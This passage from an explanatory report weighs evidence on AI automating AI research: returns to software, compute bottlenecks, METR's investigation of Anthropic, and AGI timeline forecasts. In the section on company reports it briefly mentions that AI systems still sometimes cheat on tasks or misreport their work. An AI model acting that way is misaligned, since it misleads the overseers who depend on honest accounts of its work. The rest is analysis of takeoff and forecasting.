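| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but three of the five ranges extend well below 1, as does the range for Ho and Whitfill's third subfield (0.38 to 2.71). The estimates are also not fully independent, because Davidson or Ho worked on each one.

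Chan and colleagues calculate how values like these would affect the pace of progress after full automation. They use an r of about 1.4, the average of Ho and Whitfill's results. They assume that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to halve the computation needed for training. Each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

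This calculation assumes that AI does all of the research, that r stays constant, and that neither chips nor data run short. It also assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the quality of the software. It is conservative in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and so leaves out any jump in speed when millions of AI researchers first join a few thousand human ones.

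The result depends heavily on the gap between λ and β, the two exponents whose ratio is r. Chan and colleagues use a gap of 0.39, and the pace of progress rises tenfold once software is about 370 times as efficient as at the start. If the gap were 0.1, r would still be above 1, but the same acceleration would take about five years and require software ten billion times as efficient. Progress might well reach some physical limit before then, so an r above 1 is not enough for a large explosion.

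The estimates of r could also be wrong in either direction. They come from years in which developers used rapidly growing amounts of computing power, so they may credit software with gains that depended on larger training runs. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, helps much more at large scale than at small. If the number of chips stopped growing, r might be lower. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a field, which could make their estimate of r too high or too low.

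### Experiments, chips and data

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the number of automated researchers grew while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers might have no chips to run their experiments on.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) uses changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to estimate how well one can replace the other. The answer depends on the form of their model. If useful experiments can stay the same size while frontier models grow, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and an explosion remains possible. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, researchers and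 chips have to increase together. In that case, according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data imply that software alone cannot cause an explosion.

More efficient software does not remove this second bottleneck. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments, each a hundredth of the size of its largest training run, and its researchers then make training twice as efficient. The company can now train a model that would previously have needed twice as much computation. But experiments that are informative about this model would also have needed twice as much computation before, so the company can still run only 100 of them, however many researchers it has.

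Nobody knows which form is more accurate. Developers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might improve these predictions. But small experiments may show little about what works at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power some teams get. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

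Chips could also hold back progress if new algorithms only help in larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this limit with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If training compute is 100, raising algorithm quality from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, but further improvement in the algorithms has no effect until the developer has more chips.

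Data is probably less of a problem for AI research than for many other subjects. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress beyond 2028, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. But in mathematics and coding, developers increasingly train models on the models' own attempts, because a computer can check which attempts succeed. Automated researchers can similarly change a training program and see whether it runs better. Testing an idea in biology often requires slow and expensive laboratory work.

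The acceleration could be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check, including much of AI research, while its usefulness in the wider economy rises much more slowly. They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until another part limits further progress. If software already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency, even a perfect researcher can only double its speed.

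### Tasks that resist automation

People may have to keep doing some of the research, which would limit its speed as Thorstad describes. A developer could raise this limit by automating more tasks, so the speed of research would depend largely on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks.

Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) modeled software and hardware research together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* According to Chan and colleagues, they found that fast enough automation in both areas could in principle cause explosive growth even if people still had to do some tasks. The model does not show which tasks will be hard to automate or for how long.

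Tadepalli tries to estimate from data how fast AI must improve for an explosion to occur, considering software alone. The model separates capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, which is how much research a given number of chips produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

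Tasks in this model can partly replace one another, which makes bottlenecks less severe. With the central values, automating 90% of the tasks could make research up to about 370 times as fast. The limit is ten times under Thorstad's stricter assumption that faster work on some tasks cannot make up for slow work on others. Research would approach the 370-fold limit only if AI were extremely efficient at the tasks it automated.

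No public list shows which research tasks AI has automated, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. Under this assumption, METR's data on how long skilled people take to complete its test tasks suggest that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. If people now do half of the work, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

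Tadepalli calculates one return for capability and another for efficiency, and both must be above 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is close to 1 because AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies has grown almost as fast, by a factor of about 2.4.

Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations that vary the inputs over plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges. The simulations show more clearly how much the result depends on efficiency, which is the weaker of the two in 80% of them. The explosion happens in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out chips for experiments and training, so it does not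 address the objection from Whitfill and Wu's second form.

### Long training runs

Some parts of research take a long time no matter how many researchers work on them. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much this would slow an explosion. In their tenfold scenario, a year's worth of progress takes five weeks, less than half the length of such a run. That pace would require shorter training runs, much larger gains from each run, or improvements that do not need a new run.

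More efficient training would let a developer reach the same capability sooner, and developers can improve a model repeatedly after its main training. How far either method can go is unknown. If each new generation required a long training run, progress might still be very fast, but Ord's analysis of improvement in rounds suggests that the waiting time would limit how much it could speed up.

### What companies and their staff report

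AI has taken over a large part of the work. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers about the next step in a project 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. But Chan and colleagues note that AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 also fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

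Anthropic also tries to measure how much of its research AI does on its own. It divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Outsiders can't check the ratings because Anthropic published only the totals. The share could also rise without research speeding up, if AI took over tasks but did them no faster than staff.

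Other measures have similar gaps. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that OpenAI thinks the work is worth paying for, but it doesn't measure research output. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation, which some of his colleagues disagree with, assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before.

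Surveys ask about output more directly, but people seem to be poor judges of their own productivity. Technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew that earlier research had found gaps between how much people thought AI helped and how much it did. An influential 2025 study found that AI made software engineers less productive. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and wording.

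Cunningham and colleagues use these rough numbers to ask whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

- The return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to research effort. They take this to be about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
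- The effect of better algorithms on AI capability, which they put at about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.
- The effect of more capable AI on research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

With these values, the acceleration sustains itself if each additional ECI point increases research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineering productivity. Staff later said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

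The fourfold figure is probably too high, which supports their conclusion. But the threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. They call their calculation very rough, and it doesn't rule out that the loop was already close to sustaining itself.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

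On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews with staff.

METR found that Anthropic's models' scores on the company's version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". Considering all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though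 it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Faster AI progress does not by itself show that AI caused the speedup. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several possible explanations for a jump in Anthropic's scores in spring 2026, including that the company was catching up with its rivals or had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. He did not think at the time that AI was making Anthropic's researchers several times as productive. New methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

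METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration. Reasoning models are also an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI introduced its first one in September 2024, well inside METR's baseline period. METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier rate, it alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times that rate.

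AI's share of the acceleration is harder to assess than the acceleration itself. Staff told METR that AI mainly helps people with their research and that fully autonomous work contributes less, though there were signs that this would soon change. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because a company as a whole does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

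Readers also cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most useful, because Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information from the public version of the report, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration would have helped other developers go faster.

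Estimates of the acceleration depend partly on unreleased models. Anthropic's report on its model Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi thinks one could still argue, from public models alone, that there was a single jump and little other change in the rate. METR adds that the index might exaggerate the real improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. It also warns that its estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

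Research can double its pace without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. If AI makes every researcher twice as productive and then stops becoming more useful, progress is twice as fast as before but does not keep speeding up. The company METR observed was also growing rapidly, whereas a software explosion would have to continue without additional chips or people. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident in this conclusion. A pace that kept rising as the growth in staff and chips slowed would be stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

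## What timeline forecasts predict, and which assume self-acceleration

Within a week of METR's report on Anthropic, a well-known group of forecasters had moved its predicted dates earlier. The dates were for when AI systems will be able to do particular kinds of work, and such predictions don't depend on any claim about an intelligence explosion. Someone could correctly predict the year when AI will write all of a company's code without knowing whether research will then speed up.

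A "timeline" can forecast any of several events. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists some of them: the first AI with a given ability, its first large effect on the physical world, the end of human involvement in AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and human extinction. Years could separate these events. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario *AI 2027*, thought superhuman coders might well arrive soon but disagreed with the scenario's team about when superintelligence would follow.

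### Surveys, panels and platforms

In the largest surveys, AI researchers forecast dates using their own reasoning. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. For the same question, the 2022 survey gave a date of 2060.

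Other respondents to the 2023 survey gave dates for when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined forecast was 2116. That is 69 years later than the forecast for tasks, even though the two events are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The change of wording therefore affected the forecasts more than any AI progress between the two surveys did, so neither date deserves much weight by itself.

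The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' two answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

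Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and revise them at any time. In late July 2026, its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker milestone requires one system to pass several tests, including a conversation test, a school-leavers' mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger one has harder tests and also requires the system to assemble a model car, so it depends partly on robotics. A system could pass both sets of tests without doing any AI research, so the four years between the dates are not a forecast of takeoff.

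These numbers don't show how respondents expect AI to advance. A respondent who says 2047 may expect steady progress until then, or slow progress followed by an intelligence explosion in 2046.

### Extending METR's trend

Forecasters who want a transparent method usually start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. Wiblin (2026) explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that this horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. By July 2026, the best models could often do tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours, and METR had run out of tests hard enough to measure them well.

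A forecast from this trend needs a starting level, a doubling time and a target. If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours, the target is seven doublings away. AI reaches it in August 2028 if each doubling takes four months, and in the spring of 2030 if each takes seven. If the target is three working years, the earlier date moves to February 2029. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI can do research projects that take months. They treat whether research would then accelerate as a separate question.

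Wiblin gives four reasons to be careful with the trend:

- The tests consist of well-specified software, security and machine-learning tasks, which are probably what AI does best.
- Coding is only part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what the staff of AI companies do. Messier parts could lag by many years.
- METR times people who have never seen the software before. Someone who works on it every day might need a tenth of the time for some tasks.
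- A 50% success rate is too low to replace anyone. By METR's rule of thumb, AI always succeeds at a third of the tasks at that level, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest.

The last two points mostly change how many doublings remain, and at four months per doubling, a tenfold error shifts the forecast by a little over a year. The first two are more serious. If AI improves quickly only on tasks whose answers a computer can check, further doublings on METR's tests won't show when it can run a research project whose goals are unclear.

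Forecasters also go wrong when they extend steep trends too far. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its rate from the first half of 2026, it would equal the output of the world economy in early 2028.

### How AI 2027 made the doublings shrink

The best-known forecast to go beyond straight extrapolation is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It came from the AI Futures Project, a small research group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy at OpenAI. The forecast describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superhuman. The title led many readers to think the group expected AGI in 2027, but the team explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been its single most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later.

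Eli Lifland, another member of the team, recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he began writing. By publication it was 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, so about four in five futures would be slower.

The dates came from a separate forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) predicts when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extends METR's time horizon until it reaches the level a superhuman coder would need. In some runs of the model, each doubling of the horizon takes as long as the last, while in others each takes less time, which the team called "superexponential" growth.

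Suppose that the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 months and so on. After n of them, the time that has passed is

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit within 40 months.

| Doublings completed | Months, if each takes 4 months | Months, if each is 10% shorter |
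|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 40 | 26.1 |
| 20 | 80 | 35.1 |
| 50 | 200 | 39.8 |
| Infinitely many | Never | 40 |

This is the hyperbolic growth described earlier, with a growth exponent p of about 1.15, so the time horizon has a mathematical singularity. The calculation does not include feedback from AI speeding up research, which the model added separately and which began well before the superhuman coder. Each doubling takes less time than the last because the forecasters think the step to tasks twice as long gets easier as tasks get longer. An AI that can manage a month-long project may need to learn little more to manage a two-month one, while going from one day to two may require real skill in planning. If AI outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon becomes infinite, which cannot happen under ordinary exponential growth.

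### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the model, after going through its code and discussing it with the authors. The criticism focused on the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. The blogger found the arguments for this weak and the resulting curve a poor match for the earlier history of AI, and showed that several quite different curves fit the few available measurements about equally well.

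The starting level also hardly matters when a curve becomes infinite at a fixed date. In the example above, an AI that starts with a time horizon of one hour reaches 2,000 hours in about 27 months. An AI that starts at one second, 3,600 times lower, takes about 36 months. With constant four-month doublings, the lower start would add nearly four years instead of nine months. The results of those runs therefore depend much more on the assumption that doubling times shrink than on what AI can do today.

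Lifland accepted some of the errors and corrected the published forecast, but the authors still argued it was a real possibility that each doubling would take less time than the last. They had never presented the model as their whole case. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. He had also lengthened his forecast in May 2025, before titotal's post, in response to other feedback.

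titotal was right about how little the measurements constrained the result. The model is better understood as a precise statement of what its authors believed, and a reader who doubted their assumptions had no reason to accept its date. That does not make the assumptions false. The team itself later moved some way towards titotal's position. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons: nobody knows which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to fully automated coding, and people disagree strongly about how far the doublings shrink.

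### Three revisions in eleven months

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. The new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the median date for full automation of coding about three to five years later, mainly because it better represented how AI automates research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), another copy of the announcement, the new model predicted a smaller speedup in research before AI could do all the coding.

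From then on the project mainly forecast the automated coder, a milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team had shortened its assumed doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months, and had reduced the time horizon it thought an automated coder needs from three years to one. At a constant four months per doubling, the second change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

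In August 2026 the team published these forecasts for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three share a model, but the dates by which they consider the milestone 90% likely are forty years apart. They agree much more on how soon it could come than on how long it might take if something goes wrong.

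By then the team preferred to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast for an automated coder is May 2028.

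This method's input, uplift, is easier to interpret than a time horizon but harder to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4, while a METR study found one between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its own estimate was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. With a starting value of 1.04 and everything else unchanged, the method forecasts that the automated coder will arrive in the spring of 2030.

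The team also extrapolated revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the team may have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already thought, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

*AI 2027* can also be checked against events. In August, its team judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65% in an earlier assessment. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the team's own estimate, AI was giving researchers only 17% of the uplift that the scenario had predicted. The team replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken its prediction. Revenue shows that customers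 find AI useful, but a feedback loop would be driven by the uplift to AI researchers.

### What moved by five months

METR's report changed the team's view of that uplift. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

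The update focuses on two milestones that come after the automated coder. A superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now expected this in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

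According to the project's update, the speed-up from AI in November 2026 was five months ahead of where *AI 2027* had placed it. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports this figure as a five-month shift in the project's timeline, but the forecasts moved further. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027, and Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance before 2029.

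Few others moved as far. thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and complained that anyone who needed METR's report to change their mind had ignored months of similar evidence from the companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still thought them more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

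### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Event and definition | Date | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 | 2023 survey; 2060 a year earlier |
| AI Impacts, survey | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 | 2023 survey; 2164 a year earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
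| Metaculus, platform | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a set of tests | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus, platform | "First general AI system": harder tests, including a physical one | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Extrapolations cited by Chan and colleagues | AI does research projects that take months | Mid-2028 | September 2026 |
| *AI 2027* model, with feedback | Superhuman coder: does all of the best engineer's coding, faster and more cheaply | December 2028 | 2025; since replaced |
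| AI Futures Model, with feedback | Automated coder: a company would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI | November 2027 to January 2030 | August 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, several methods | Superhuman AI researcher: AI alone is worth more than the best human researchers without AI | 2027 | November 2026 |

The dates are medians, except in the row for Chan and colleagues and in the last row, where the authors say only that the event is likely in that year.

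### How much of each date depends on feedback

Nobody knows whether respondents to the surveys and forecasting platforms assumed self-acceleration. Forecasts that extend METR's trend don't explicitly model AI speeding up its own development, but the trend may already include some of that effect. If AI helped shorten the doubling time from seven months to four, a forecaster who uses four months is assuming that this help continues.

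The AI Futures Project's forecasts are more revealing because the team publishes versions with and without feedback. Its November update gives these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Does AI speed up research further? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste | No | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research it has automated | No | Late 2027 |
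| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | No | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | Yes | February 2027 |

The first method is a simplified version of the full model, so these two are the fairest to compare. The full model's date is five to seven months earlier, but further feedback accounts for only part of the difference. In the runs that match METR's estimate, AI also usually starts with better research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Kokotajlo's August forecast shows a similar gap, from May 2028 in his simple extrapolation to November 2027 in his final forecast.

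Assuming feedback before the milestone therefore moved these dates by months, whereas the same kind of assumption had moved the median by years in December 2025. Part of the reason is probably that a rising pace has more time to build up when the milestone is further away. The methods without further feedback also already include help from AI, because they start from the pace of late 2026, which METR attributes largely to AI.

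The February 2027 date is also fragile because it relies on one METR estimate, measured at one company and given with a wide margin of error. The team obtained the date by discarding every simulated future that did not match this estimate, which left only futures to which its model had assigned very low probabilities. When the team also required the simulations to match a much smaller speed-up in May 2026, the date became later.

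What happens after the milestone depends much more on feedback. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes a December 2025 model in which AI automates first coding and then research taste, followed by a third stage called "The intelligence explosion". If a company had a superhuman AI researcher but research did not speed up, AI that could do all white-collar work might still be years away. The forecast 35–65% chance of both kinds of AI before 2028 makes sense only if the second follows the first within months. Tom Davidson's simple model, which the update also uses, produces superintelligence in about a year, but only by assuming a software intelligence explosion.

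The August version of the team's model now includes the time needed to train a new system before anyone can benefit from better algorithms, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, went further and set a minimum of six months for a quarter of his simulated takeoffs, to allow for possible delays that the model leaves out. He also limited the length of many of the slow ones, because the model doesn't account for the possibility that AI might speed up chip design and production.

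### Why one group says 2050 and another says 2027

Some of the gap comes from different definitions of success. AI Impacts asks about every task, including physical ones, whereas an automated coder only has to write software. A person could consistently expect the coder in 2028 and a machine that can do every task in 2047.

The AI Futures Project's modellers predict a harder achievement than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does, yet expect it more than twenty years earlier, so definitions do not explain the gap between the two forecasts. The panel's AGI must beat a 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work. The project's most demanding milestone short of superintelligence, an AI that can automate white-collar work, must beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

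The modellers also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, while the panel was asked what will happen, which leaves room for regulation, war or a collapse in investment. A company might also have such an AI for a while before most of a panel agreed that it existed. These differences could explain several years of the gap. But the panel's date excludes the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, and including it would widen the gap. The panel also answered six months before METR's report, and some members may have changed their minds since.

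Different beliefs about acceleration could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose both groups agreed in the spring of 2026 that AGI was 24 years of progress away at the current pace. If the pace stays constant, AGI arrives in 2050. If the pace doubles every year, that progress takes just over four years, and AGI arrives in 2030. The groups' forecasts could therefore differ by 20 years without either group being wrong about what AI could do in 2026 or how much progress remained.

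The modellers think AGI is much less than 24 years away, even at the current pace. Their extrapolations without further acceleration reach a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2028. A panellist who expects AGI in 2050 must think either that progress will slow down a lot or that the measures the modellers extrapolate have little to do with the hardest parts of professional work. The two groups disagree about progress before the milestone mainly because they disagree about those measures. Someone could reject an intelligence explosion entirely and still expect a superhuman AI researcher within two years.

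The best evidence for the panel's side comes from real work rather than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicts. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier.

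Four months at one company is a short record. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic has published less detail, while METR's finding concerned well-specified tasks. Both could be right if AI is improving at these tasks twice as fast as before, but only slowly at unclear ones. The arrival date of a superhuman AI researcher would then depend on how much of AI research consists of unclear tasks, which Wiblin counts among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

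## What it means to say that the singularity has begun

While forecasters argued about when AI would take over AI research, several technology executives announced that the singularity had already started. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, and Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, both collect statements of this kind. The main ones are:

| Date | Speaker | Setting | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
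| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Essay on his blog | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk, co-founder and now rival of OpenAI | Public remark | "we have entered the singularity" |
| April 2026 | Patrick Collison, Stripe | Company event | "day 119 of the singularity" |
| May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | After Google's I/O conference | "in the foothills of the singularity" |
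| 22 July 2026 | Musk | Post on X | "We are in the Singularity" |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | The podcast *Relentless* | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
| 19 August 2026 | Stripe's founders | Letter to investors | "January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" |
| 17 October 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | Lecture at the IMF meetings in Bangkok | "The singularity is here" |

Some executives don't describe AI progress as a singularity. Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up", as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports. Shivam counts Huang among those who used the word "singularity", but the remark he cites, from a podcast in March, was that AGI had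 effectively arrived. These views are consistent, since a machine could match people at most work without setting off runaway progress.

### What the speakers meant

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman uses the vocabulary of earlier writers on the subject. He opens by referring to an event horizon, which is how Vinge understood the singularity, and to a takeoff, which is Bostrom's term. He then calls the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and later describes progress as "one smooth curve".

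Altman's argument in the essay relies mainly on the idea that progress follows a smooth curve. He expects the singularity to happen "bit by bit", as each new ability first amazes people and then becomes routine, and he thinks that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. This is the singularity in Kurzweil's sense of accelerating change, described less dramatically. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that people also did those things in 1000 BCE, so Altman is predicting little more than that people will be alive.

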